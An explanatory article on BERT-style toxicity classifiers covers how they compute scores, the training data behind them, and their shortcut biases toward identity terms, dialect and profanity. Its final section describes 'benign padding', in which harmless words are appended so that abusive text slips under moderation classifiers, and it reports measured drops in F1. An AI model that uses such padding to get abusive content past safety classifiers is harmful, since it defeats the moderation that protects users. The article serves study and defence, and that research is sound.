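# BERT-style toxicity classifiers in content moderation and their weakness to surface changes in text

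## How does a BERT-style model turn a comment into a toxicity score?

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely people are to judge a text abusive, usually as a number between 0 and 1. News sites, forums and social media platforms use these scores to sort comments for human moderators, hide some of them, or warn commenters before they post. Researchers use them to measure incivility across millions of posts and to filter training text for language models. Many of these classifiers build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on one of its descendants. They are fast and cheap to run, and they separate abusive from harmless text well when comments resemble their training data. But the way they compute the score gives them a known weakness. Small changes to a text, such as harmless extra sentences or odd spacing, can move the score a good deal even though a human reader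 still sees the same insult.

### Toxicity, offensive language and hate speech

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. This definition is based on the comment's likely effect on a reader and doesn't specify forbidden words or a particular kind of victim.

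*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes toxicity, which covers rude or unreasonable language in general, from hate speech, which targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. "Only a nitwit would post this" is toxic but not hate speech. A polite sentence urging landlords to turn away tenants of one faith is hate speech on most definitions, even though it contains no rude words. Offensive language is an even looser term. The organisers of SemEval-2019, a competition for language researchers, counted any post containing profanity or a direct or veiled insult as offensive. Under that rule, a post that swears in delight at a late goal is offensive, though it is hardly toxic.

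Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that papers repeatedly treated the toxicity score as a measure of hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that these are different concepts. The definition of toxicity also varies. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reproduces Jigsaw's instructions to its raters, which describe a comment that is rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise" likely to drive someone away. Rudeness alone was therefore enough for the label, whereas the public definition requires that the comment also be likely to make someone leave. It is also disputed whether toxicity does drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), who removed toxic content from social media feeds and found that people then spent less time there. It is safest to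 read a toxicity score as a prediction of how a particular group of raters would have labelled the text.

### From text to score

The software first splits the nitwit comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model treats as single units. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, called WordPieces. Common words like "only" and "post" have their own entries. The software splits rarer words into pieces that are in the vocabulary, so "nitwit" might become "nit" and "wit". Such splits are uncommon in ordinary prose. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 8% of the words in its data were split. The software also adds a special token, [CLS], at the front and a separator at the end. With these two tokens, the split "nitwit" and the full stop, the six-word comment becomes ten tokens.

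Texts that go through the model together must have equal length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with a filler symbol, [PAD]. An attention mask of ones and zeros, described in *SS-BERT* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2021), makes the model ignore the filler. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the software cuts off anything beyond that before the text reaches the model. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective had a tighter limit that was missing from its published documentation. It scored only the first 501 characters.

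Each token now becomes a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in BERT's smaller standard size. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the text, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text in the input (a lone comment counts as the first). Without the position vector, "you are not stupid, he is" and "he is not stupid, you are" would be indistinguishable to the later layers because they contain the same tokens.

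Those layers do most of their work through self-attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. The formula is short:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The model computes them by multiplying the token vectors by three learned matrices. $K^{T}$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped, so $QK^{T}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which grows as the two vectors point in more similar directions. The number of entries in each query or key is $d_k$, which is 64 in BERT's smaller size. The dot product of two random vectors has variance $d_k$ if their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$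 keeps the numbers in a workable range, since Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large values would slow down learning. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each number in a row and divides by the row's total, giving positive weights that sum to 1. If the scaled values in a row were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by $V$ then gives each token a weighted average of the values of all tokens, including its own.

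In this way, the vector for "nit" can include the information that "wit" follows, and the vectors for both can include information from "would post this", which turns a noun into a remark about another commenter. BERT is an encoder, which means it outputs vectors rather than new text. It processes the whole text at once, so each token's vector can include information from the tokens on both sides. Each layer of the smaller BERT runs twelve attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer then joins their outputs and passes each token's vector through a small feed-forward network. Both steps add their result to the incoming vector, so earlier information is kept. The model has twelve of these layers, for a total of 144 heads.

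After the last layer, every token has a new vector, and the classifier reduces these to a single vector in a step called pooling. A BERT classifier usually keeps only the [CLS] vector. Since [CLS] is not a word, any information its vector holds about the comment must have come from the other tokens through attention. Clark and colleagues measured how widely [CLS] spreads its attention on segments of Wikipedia text of up to 128 tokens. In the last layer, its attention weights had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, about the same as an even spread over 49 tokens. This broad attention is consistent with [CLS] acting as a summary of the text, though the measurement comes from BERT before any training on toxicity, which could narrow the spread. Other designs pool differently, for instance by averaging all the vectors or taking the largest value in each dimension.

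What remains is simple arithmetic. A linear layer multiplies the [CLS] vector $h$ by a list of learned weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$z = w\cdot h + b, \qquad p=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the nitwit comment has $z = 0.85$, its score is 0.70. Each site's operator chooses the threshold for flagging, so a site that uses 0.6 would flag the comment, but one that uses 0.8 would not. The sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so the same change in $z$ affects borderline scores more than extreme ones. An edit that lowers $z$ by 0.45 would reduce the nitwit comment's score from 0.70 to 0.60, but would reduce the score of a grossly abusive comment with $z = 4$ only from 0.98 to 0.97.

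Services that report several attributes, such as insult and threat, give each its own weights and sigmoid because a comment can have more than one attribute.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the annotators

Two rounds of training set the 110 million learned numbers in the smaller BERT model. In the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used 3.3 billion words of unlabeled text from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and left the rest unchanged, so that the model would not depend on a symbol that never appears in real use. They also trained the model to predict from the [CLS] vector whether one passage really followed another. Neither task concerns abuse, and Devlin and colleagues note that the [CLS]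 vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the second round.

In the second round of training, called fine-tuning, the developer adds the linear layer, which has 768 new weights and a constant for a single toxicity score, and then adjusts all the numbers in the model using comments that people have labelled. *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022) describes one setup in which Jigsaw's researchers fine-tuned BERT on 1.8 million comments, in a million steps of 64 comments each.

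Every step compares the score $p$ with the label $y$ by means of the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

With $y = 1$ for toxic, a score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 and a score of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The slope of this loss with respect to $z$ is $p - y$, and training adjusts the model's weights to shrink that difference. The model can learn to use any feature of the text that helps, including shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the label in the training data but do not determine it in general.

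The value of $y$ comes from human judgments, and because people disagree about abuse, developers collect several for each comment. For *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia from which Perspective partly grew, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had at least ten crowd workers judge each comment. The workers first had to pass a test, but their agreement still reached only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is in line with other crowdsourced work on abuse. Carelessness alone does not explain the disagreement. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), whether participants rated a comment as toxic correlated with their own experience of harassment, their membership of a frequently targeted group and their attitudes to filtering.

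When ten workers label a comment, a developer can train the model on the majority verdict or on the fraction who saw an attack. If seven of the ten see an attack, the label is 1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. With a label of 0.7, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the score is exactly 0.7, and it rises to 0.93 at a score of 0.95. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both kinds of label, using simpler models than BERT. For their best model, training on fractions raised the rank correlation between scores and the share of workers who saw an attack from 0.59 to 0.68. More surprisingly, it also made the model slightly better at predicting the majority verdict.

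According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on the code-sharing site GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that the scores do not correspond to agreement among annotators, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Suppose that 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity on such a balanced set, or odds of 4 to 1. On a site where 8% of comments are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 4 × 8/92, or a chance of about 26%. It therefore seems wiser to use scores to rank comments, and to set the threshold using labelled comments from the site in question.

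### The data behind the Jigsaw competitions

Much of the field relies on two datasets of comments. The first comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Wulczyn and colleagues extracted 63 million comments posted there between 2004 and 2015 and had 115,737 of them labelled. Only 0.9% of a random sample were attacks, which is too few for training, so they added comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of each block. Of those, 16.9% were attacks.

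Jigsaw later ran three public contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The first, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, used 159,571 Wikipedia comments labelled with six categories that can overlap. Zhao and colleagues report that about 10% of the comments are labelled toxic, 5% obscene, 5% insult, 1% severe toxic, 1% identity hate and 0.3% threat. In total, 16,225 comments have at least one label. A classifier trained on this set therefore has thousands of examples of insults but only around 500 of threats.

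The second contest drew on Civil Comments, an archive from a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues introduced this set of nearly 2 million comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). For about 450,000 comments, raters also marked which identities the text mentions, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, so that researchers could check whether classifiers penalise comments merely for mentioning an identity. The third contest, in 2020, supplied English training data and tested entries on six other languages.

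Both archives contain comments from particular sites and years, and raters saw them one at a time, mostly without the surrounding conversation. Classifiers trained on these ratings have the same limits.

### Recall, precision and F1

A hypothetical site has 1,000 comments, of which 80 (8%) are toxic, a little below the share in the first Kaggle set. A classifier flags 90 comments, with the following result.

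| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not toxic | 30 | 890 | 920 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches: 60 of 80, or 0.75. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are in fact toxic: 60 of 90, or 0.67. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and costs recall. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, puts them into one number and stays low if either is low:

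$$F_1=\frac{2\times \text{precision}\times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\approx 0.71$$

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. That is only three percentage points higher than the score of a program that never flags anything. Accuracy also changes little when comments evade the classifier. If small edits pushed half of the 60 caught comments below the threshold, recall would fall from 0.75 to 0.38 and F1 from 0.71 to 0.43, but accuracy would fall only from 95% to 92%.

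Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common toxic comments are. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, ran on a stream in which 0.9% of comments are toxic, as in the random Wikipedia sample, its precision would drop to about 0.17, meaning that about five in six flags would be false alarms.

Many papers also report AUC because it needs no threshold. Borkan and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1.0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC is useful for comparing models, but it does not measure how many toxic comments will score below the threshold a moderator uses.

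### The main systems

Later models of this type build on BERT. RoBERTa, which researchers at Facebook released in 2019, keeps BERT's architecture but drops the second pre-training task and trains for longer on roughly ten times as much text. HateBERT, by Tommaso Caselli and colleagues (2021), continues BERT's hidden-word training on about 1.5 million messages from communities that Reddit had banned for abusive content. The idea is that a model already trained on this vocabulary will need fewer labelled examples during fine-tuning. ModernBERT, from late 2024, updates the design and accepts 8,192 tokens instead of 512. Encoders of this kind remain in use. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), Jeon, Medler and colleagues fine-tuned a model from the ModernBERT family to detect harmful answers from chatbots, because large language models are slow and expensive in that role.

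According to Hartmann and colleagues, Detoxify is the open classifier that researchers use most. Unitary released it in 2020, with a model for each of the three Jigsaw contests. The "original" version is based on BERT and the "unbiased" version on RoBERTa, according to a copy of the documentation on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Other companies have built Detoxify into their products. Amazon's SageMaker service offers it as a ready-made detector for checking the output of language models, according to the documentation page *Toxicity*.

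Perspective is by far the most used of these systems. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports over 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day, but the service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective has used different models over time, only some of them BERT-style. Rieder and Skop trace its beginnings to a "bag of words" approach, which ignores word order, and then to neural networks built on ready-made word vectors. *ConvAI at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Pavlopoulos, Thain and colleagues, 2019) found that Perspective beat a fine-tuned BERT at detecting toxicity, so a larger training set could evidently make up for an older design.

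*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) describes Perspective as a multilingual BERT model distilled into a convolutional network for each language. Distillation means training a small, fast model to reproduce the scores of a large one, called the teacher. The small networks that Chvasta and colleagues describe respond to runs of two to six tokens and keep only the strongest response to each pattern, wherever it occurs in the text. The small network matched its BERT teacher on familiar comments from the Civil Comments test set, but its AUC was 0.66 against the teacher's 0.83 on HateCheck, a collection of purpose-built test cases for hate detection.

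A third design followed in December 2021, when Jigsaw added ten languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, a Charformer, which has no fixed vocabulary. It reads the raw bytes of the text and weights blocks of one to four bytes at every position to form its own flexible word pieces. The rest of the model resembles BERT, with a stack of attention layers, a summary vector from the first position, and a sigmoid. Across twelve languages it averaged an AUC of 0.919, against 0.840 for a BERT model that Jigsaw had tailored to online comments, though the BERT model was slightly better in English. At launch, Jigsaw kept the languages Perspective already served, including English, on their existing models and planned to move them to the new one later.

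A finding about "Perspective" therefore applies to one language at one date. Jigsaw also retrained the models without offering numbered versions that users could keep using. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text snippets for testing language models, the number of snippets labelled toxic fell by 49%, although the text was unchanged.

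## What does such a classifier learn to treat as toxic?

The fine-tuning data contains comments and labels, but not the reasons raters found a comment toxic. The model may learn to look for insults, but also for swear words, the names of religions or the length of the comment. A trained classifier therefore relies on a mixture of good evidence and shortcuts. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) calls a word's link to the label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help decide the label, and spurious otherwise. Both "idiot" and "gay" appear more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones, but only the link for "idiot" is genuine.

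### How a shortcut arises

Suppose a training set has 10,000 comments, of which 800 are toxic, and 200 comments contain the word "gay". These counts are invented.

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "gay" | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| Does not contain it | 740 | 9,060 | 9,800 | 7.6% |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 | 8% |

Most comments with the word are harmless. Now take the simplest possible classifier, which has a constant $b$ and a single weight $w$ that it adds when the word is present. If it starts by scoring every comment at 0.08, its scores for the 200 comments add up to 16, but 60 of them are toxic. The slope of the loss is $p - y$ for each comment, which comes to 16 − 60 = −44 in total, so training raises $w$. It settles where the 200 scores add up to 60:

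$$w=\ln\frac{60}{140}-\ln\frac{740}{9060}\approx -0.847+2.505=1.658$$

A real classifier has many other features, which would change this figure. But if the word kept that weight, adding it to a harmless sentence with $z = -1$ would raise the score from 0.27 to 0.66, enough to cross a threshold of 0.6.

BERT can do better in principle, because its vector for "gay" depends on the surrounding words. It could learn that the word is harmless in "my gay neighbour baked us a cake", but it needs enough examples of harmless use, and ordinary testing may not reveal that they are missing. Wang and Culotta point out that test comments usually come from the same source as the training comments and contain the same correlations, so a shortcut often doesn't lower test accuracy.

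In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on comments from Civil Comments, filtered so that every comment containing "people" was toxic. Before fine-tuning, the words with vectors closest to that of "people" were words like "person", "women" and "group", but afterwards they were words like "stupidity" and "idiots". The model classified 86.5% of test comments correctly when they were filtered in the same way, but only 50.3% of unfiltered comments containing "people", which is no better than guessing. The filter made the correlation artificially strong, but a similar shift occurred without it. The words closest to "Canada" changed from "Spain" and "Australia" to "ridiculous" and "stupid".

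### Names of groups

According to a review of Perspective by Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw researchers Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that their own system gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced the bias to the training data. According to Zhao and colleagues, identity terms appeared much more often in that data's toxic comments than in its non-toxic ones. Civil Comments has a similar imbalance. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all its comments are toxic, compared with 14% of those that mention women, 21% of those that mention transgender people and 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people.

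To measure the effect on scores, Borkan and colleagues ran 77,000 simple template sentences, half of them toxic, through two versions of Perspective. For each identity term, they calculated the AUC between harmless sentences with that term and toxic sentences with other terms. In the first version, the AUC was 0.43 for "homosexual", 0.57 for "gay" and 1.0 for "straight". A harmless sentence with "homosexual" was therefore more likely than not to score higher than a toxic sentence with another term. When they compared only sentences that shared a term, the AUC was at least 0.98 for all three words, which means the classifier still separated toxic sentences from harmless ones. But certain words raised the scores of both, so no single threshold suited all groups.

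Among real comments, the bias was strongest in those under 100 characters. For short comments that mentioned gay people, the first version's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely. This was partly because the imbalance in the training data was larger among short comments, and probably also because a short comment has few other words to outweigh the identity term. A classifier can also learn to use length as a shortcut if the toxic comments in its training set are typically shorter or longer than the harmless ones.

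### Dialect

Toxicity labels can be wrong when a text is written in dialect. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues (2019) found that markers of African-American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. Annotators who were told a tweet's probable dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so some of the original labels seem to reflect a misreading of the dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

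Test accuracy cannot reveal this kind of error, because a classifier that repeats the annotators' mistake is marked correct. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) still found this bias in toxic-bert, the BERT version of Detoxify, which scored text in African-American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity, on average, as text in Standard American English. For the category "identity hate" the ratio was 8.8, which may overstate the practical difference because identity hate is rare in the training data and its scores are usually low. Neither ratio measures how many harmless posts would score above a moderator's threshold.

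### Profanity

Swear words are a more useful cue than identity terms because many abusive comments contain them, but people also swear when they are pleased. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, added one common curse word to friendly sentences and scored them with Perspective. The score for "You are great" rose from 0.03 to 0.82, and the score for "Food is amazing" rose from 0.02 to 0.68. Jigsaw has since replaced the models, so these scores are out of date, but other systems have the same problem. According to Detoxify's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, the model scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

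Gröndahl and colleagues also gave tweets that were offensive but not hateful to five older hate speech classifiers, none of them based on BERT. Four of the five classed between 60% and 77% of these tweets as hate. The fifth did so for only 11%, but it couldn't really distinguish offensive tweets from hateful ones either. It had learned to link unknown words with harmless text, and on average over 40% of the words in each tweet were missing from its vocabulary.

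### HateCheck

Most of these findings concern one kind of cue at a time. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a broader test, *HATECHECK*, that separates the words of a sentence from its meaning. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and chose 29 functions that a hate speech detector should be able to perform. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats or hate phrased as a question. The other eleven cover non-hateful sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

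The researchers made most of the sentences by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. Five annotators then judged each case. Their agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect; agreement on real comments is usually far lower. The researchers then removed disputed cases and others made from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them hateful.

They tested two BERT models, fine-tuned on tweet datasets from Davidson and colleagues (2017) and Founta and colleagues (2018), and two commercial systems. The commercial systems were Perspective, using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, and Two Hat's SiftNinja, both tested in December 2020 and January 2021. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly.

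| | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements naming a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statements naming a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
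| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Non-hateful profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Abuse of objects | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| All non-hateful cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

The BERT models flagged about seven in eight examples of negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and Perspective flagged nearly all of them. They flagged counter-speech almost as often, so a moderation system built on these models would often penalise people for objecting to abuse. All four systems also wrongly flagged most reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves, for instance as a sign of pride. SiftNinja does well on the other non-hateful cases only because it flags so little, and it missed 91% of the hate.

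The BERT models' false alarms appear mainly when a sentence contains a group's name or a slur, which suggests that the models rely on shortcuts rather than having a general tendency to flag text. Training could have created such a tendency, because only 5% to 6% of the training tweets were hateful and Röttger and colleagues gave these extra weight. But it would also have caused false alarms on sentences like "I really can't stand cauliflower", and the models classified about 85% of those correctly.

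The profanity results suggest that how a classifier treats swearing depends heavily on its training labels. About three quarters of the Davidson tweets are offensive but not hateful, and Röttger and colleagues counted these as non-hateful for training. Swearing was therefore a weak predictor of the label, which probably explains why the model did not mistake it for hate. Training data also seems to explain the gap between the two BERT models on neutral statements (20.6% against 58.7%), since both have the same architecture.

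HateCheck's sentences are short, tidy and written for the test, so its error rates do not carry over to a real comment section. A good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. HateCheck also measures hate speech, not toxicity. It counts "You make me sick", addressed to one person, as non-hateful, though a toxicity classifier would be right to flag it. The suite includes misspelt hate. The BERT models' accuracy differed across target groups.

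### Attempts to remove shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to change the training data. In the invented example, adding 595 harmless comments that contain "gay" would lower the toxic share among comments with the word to 7.5%, and the weight $w$ would fall to about zero. Dixon and colleagues developed this method, adding non-toxic text that contained identity terms, and Jigsaw applied it to Perspective. In the later version that Borkan and colleagues tested, the AUC for "homosexual" rose from 0.43 to 0.91 and that for "gay" from 0.57 to 0.84. However, most of the comments Jigsaw added were short, and the scores changed much less across comments of all lengths. Developers also have to think of the relevant words in advance. Jigsaw had added no harmless comments mentioning Black or Asian people, so results for those comments did not improve.

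Other methods change the training procedure. Zhao and colleagues describe one by Kennedy and colleagues, which penalises a BERT model when hiding an identity term changes its prediction a great deal. Chew and colleagues used a method that needs no list of terms. They penalised the model for moving its internal weights far from their pre-trained values, reasoning that pre-training used no toxicity labels and so could not have taught it this shortcut. In the experiment with "people", this raised accuracy on unfiltered comments containing the word from 50.3% to 80.9%, close to the 82.2% of a model trained on unfiltered data. Accuracy on the filtered test set fell from 86.5% to 84.8%. A stricter version, which froze the encoder and trained only the final classifier, reached 70.3% and 75.3% on the same two sets, so the encoder's weights evidently need to change somewhat for the model to learn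 the task.

Fine-tuning a model on HateCheck to remove its shortcuts may teach it new ones. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, fine-tuned BERT on parts of HateCheck and tested it on the rest. Accuracy improved on functions and target groups that the model had not seen in training, but not when they held out a whole class of related functions, such as all those involving negation. On ordinary hate speech data, F1 fell. That data included a harmless tweet asking for a scholarship, written with spaces between its letters. The model's estimated probability that the tweet was non-hateful fell from 98% to 1% after fine-tuning. Every HateCheck sentence with spaced-out letters is hateful, so the model had probably learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate.

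Zhao and colleagues argue that models should not be made to ignore identity terms, which can be essential evidence because hate speech has to refer to its target group somehow. Their model, SS-BERT, keeps the terms and adds an automatic estimate of how subjective the comment is, since toxic remarks about a group tend to express opinions more than facts. It improved F1 by up to 2.43% over plain BERT and by up to 1.91% over Kennedy and colleagues' method. These gains are modest, but they show that a model can reduce its errors without discarding identity terms.

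How strongly an identity term predicts toxicity depends on the source of the comments. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts labelled for hate, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Moderation* that 85% of the sentences with neutral words for minority groups were labelled as hate. In Civil Comments, the toxic share was 28% even for mentions of gay and lesbian people. A model trained on data like HateXplain would badly misjudge comments like those in Civil Comments. Even where the correlation holds, it doesn't justify hiding every comment that contains the term. In the invented example, a 30% chance of toxicity is a sensible reason to have a moderator look at a comment sooner, but hiding all 200 comments would remove 140 harmless ones.

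To remove words selectively, Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to recognise spurious ones, using 200 to 300 hand-labelled words. This classifier compared sentences in which different words appear in nearly the same context, to test whether the choice of word changed the label. Removing the words it scored as most likely to be spurious made a simple text classifier more reliable on comments where shortcuts would otherwise mislead it. But the second classifier's AUC was between 0.66 and 0.82, so this method would also discard some good evidence.

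### Over-flagging in 2025 and 2026

Commercial services still had these biases when Hartmann and colleagues audited five of them in 2024, using over five million queries. On Civil Comments, Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless texts, and Amazon Comprehend, which uses BERT-based models, wrongly flagged 7.5%. On HateXplain, the figures were 42.3% and 44.2%. They also replaced the names of majority groups with those of minorities in otherwise identical sentences. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores on all five services, while terms for Latino people more often lowered them. The researchers then examined 928 false alarms by hand, using a method that estimates how much each word contributes to the score. In 27% of Microsoft's false alarms and 20% of Amazon's, the sentence was neutral and an identity term had triggered the flag. The share was only 6% for Perspective, possibly because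 Jigsaw had worked on the problem for years.

Large language models, which classify text according to written instructions, have since improved a great deal on this kind of test. In 2025, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* still reported that Llama-3 often mistook HateCheck's non-hateful sentences for hate, though less often when the instructions defined hate speech. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran four newer models on HateCheck for *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026). The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases, was between 0.953 and 0.966. The 2020 results work out to 0.56 and 0.57 for the BERT models and 0.69 for Perspective. HateCheck has been public for years, so the newer models may have seen its sentences in training. Even so, merely naming a group no longer seems to cause many false alarms in these models.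 Differences in over-flagging between groups largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences, and the rest came from reclaimed slurs.

Reclaimed slurs are still difficult for classifiers. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested Perspective, four general language models and four moderation models on 300 posts from an existing dataset, each containing one of three slurs, and compared their output with the judgments of members of the communities concerned. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance. WildGuard, a moderation model designed to screen requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed use. Several of the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group in question, and a classifier that receives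 only the text often lacks this information, however well balanced its training data is.

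## How far does adding harmless text lower a toxicity score?

Just as training can give a word like "gay" a weight that pushes harmless sentences over a toxicity threshold, it can give other words weights that pull an insult below it. Benign padding exploits this by adding harmless text before or after an abusive message without changing the message itself. How well it works depends heavily on the test. Adding nine positive words lowered one BERT classifier's score for a three-word insult from 0.95 to 0.30. Across a whole dataset, adding 50 words had almost no effect on a similar model, but adding 15 sentences reduced its F1 by nearly half.

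### Seven classifiers from before BERT

The idea of adding harmless text comes from spam filtering. In 2005, Lowd and Meek described "good word attacks," in which spammers inserted words that a filter associated with legitimate mail. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues tried the same approach on seven hate speech classifiers, which they rebuilt from four earlier papers. Two work on short runs of characters, one with logistic regression and one with a small neural network. The other five work on whole words. Four of those are recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, and the fifth uses logistic regression.

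The researchers appended 10 to 50 random words to every hateful text in the test sets. In one version, they drew the words from the 1,000 most common in a large collection of books, leaving out function words such as "the". In the other, they used common words from the harmless part of each classifier's own training data, which an outsider would have to know or guess. They didn't query the classifier in either version to find words that worked.

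The table gives F1 on the hateful class. The last column shows the result for common words after the researchers added padded examples to the training data.

| Classifier | Training data | No padding | Common words | Words from harmless training texts | Common words, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | Wikipedia attacks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Neural network, characters | Wikipedia attacks | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
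| CNN+GRU | Davidson tweets, two classes | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| CNN+GRU | Racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| CNN+GRU | Tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| LSTM | Racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, words | Davidson tweets, three classes | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The tweets averaged about 20 words, so after about 30 words were added, most of the text was padding. Wikipedia comments are longer, with a median of 42 words, but the two character-based classifiers still lost about a third of their F1 on them.

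The effect depended on both the classifier's design and its training data. The LSTM and one of the CNN+GRU networks were trained on the same racist and sexist tweets, but adding common words lowered the LSTM to 0.27 and the CNN+GRU only to 0.64. The same CNN+GRU design fell to 0.18 when trained on a much smaller set of tweets about refugees and Muslims.

The last classifier in the table was the only one that padding hardly affected. It sorts tweets into three classes (hateful, offensive and neither), and most of its data is offensive. Gröndahl and colleagues reason that ordinary words rarely indicate offensive speech, so padding does not move a hateful tweet into that class. This is plausible, though padding could still have moved tweets into the "neither" class, which makes up about 17% of the data. The classifier was not very good to begin with, and retraining made it worse.

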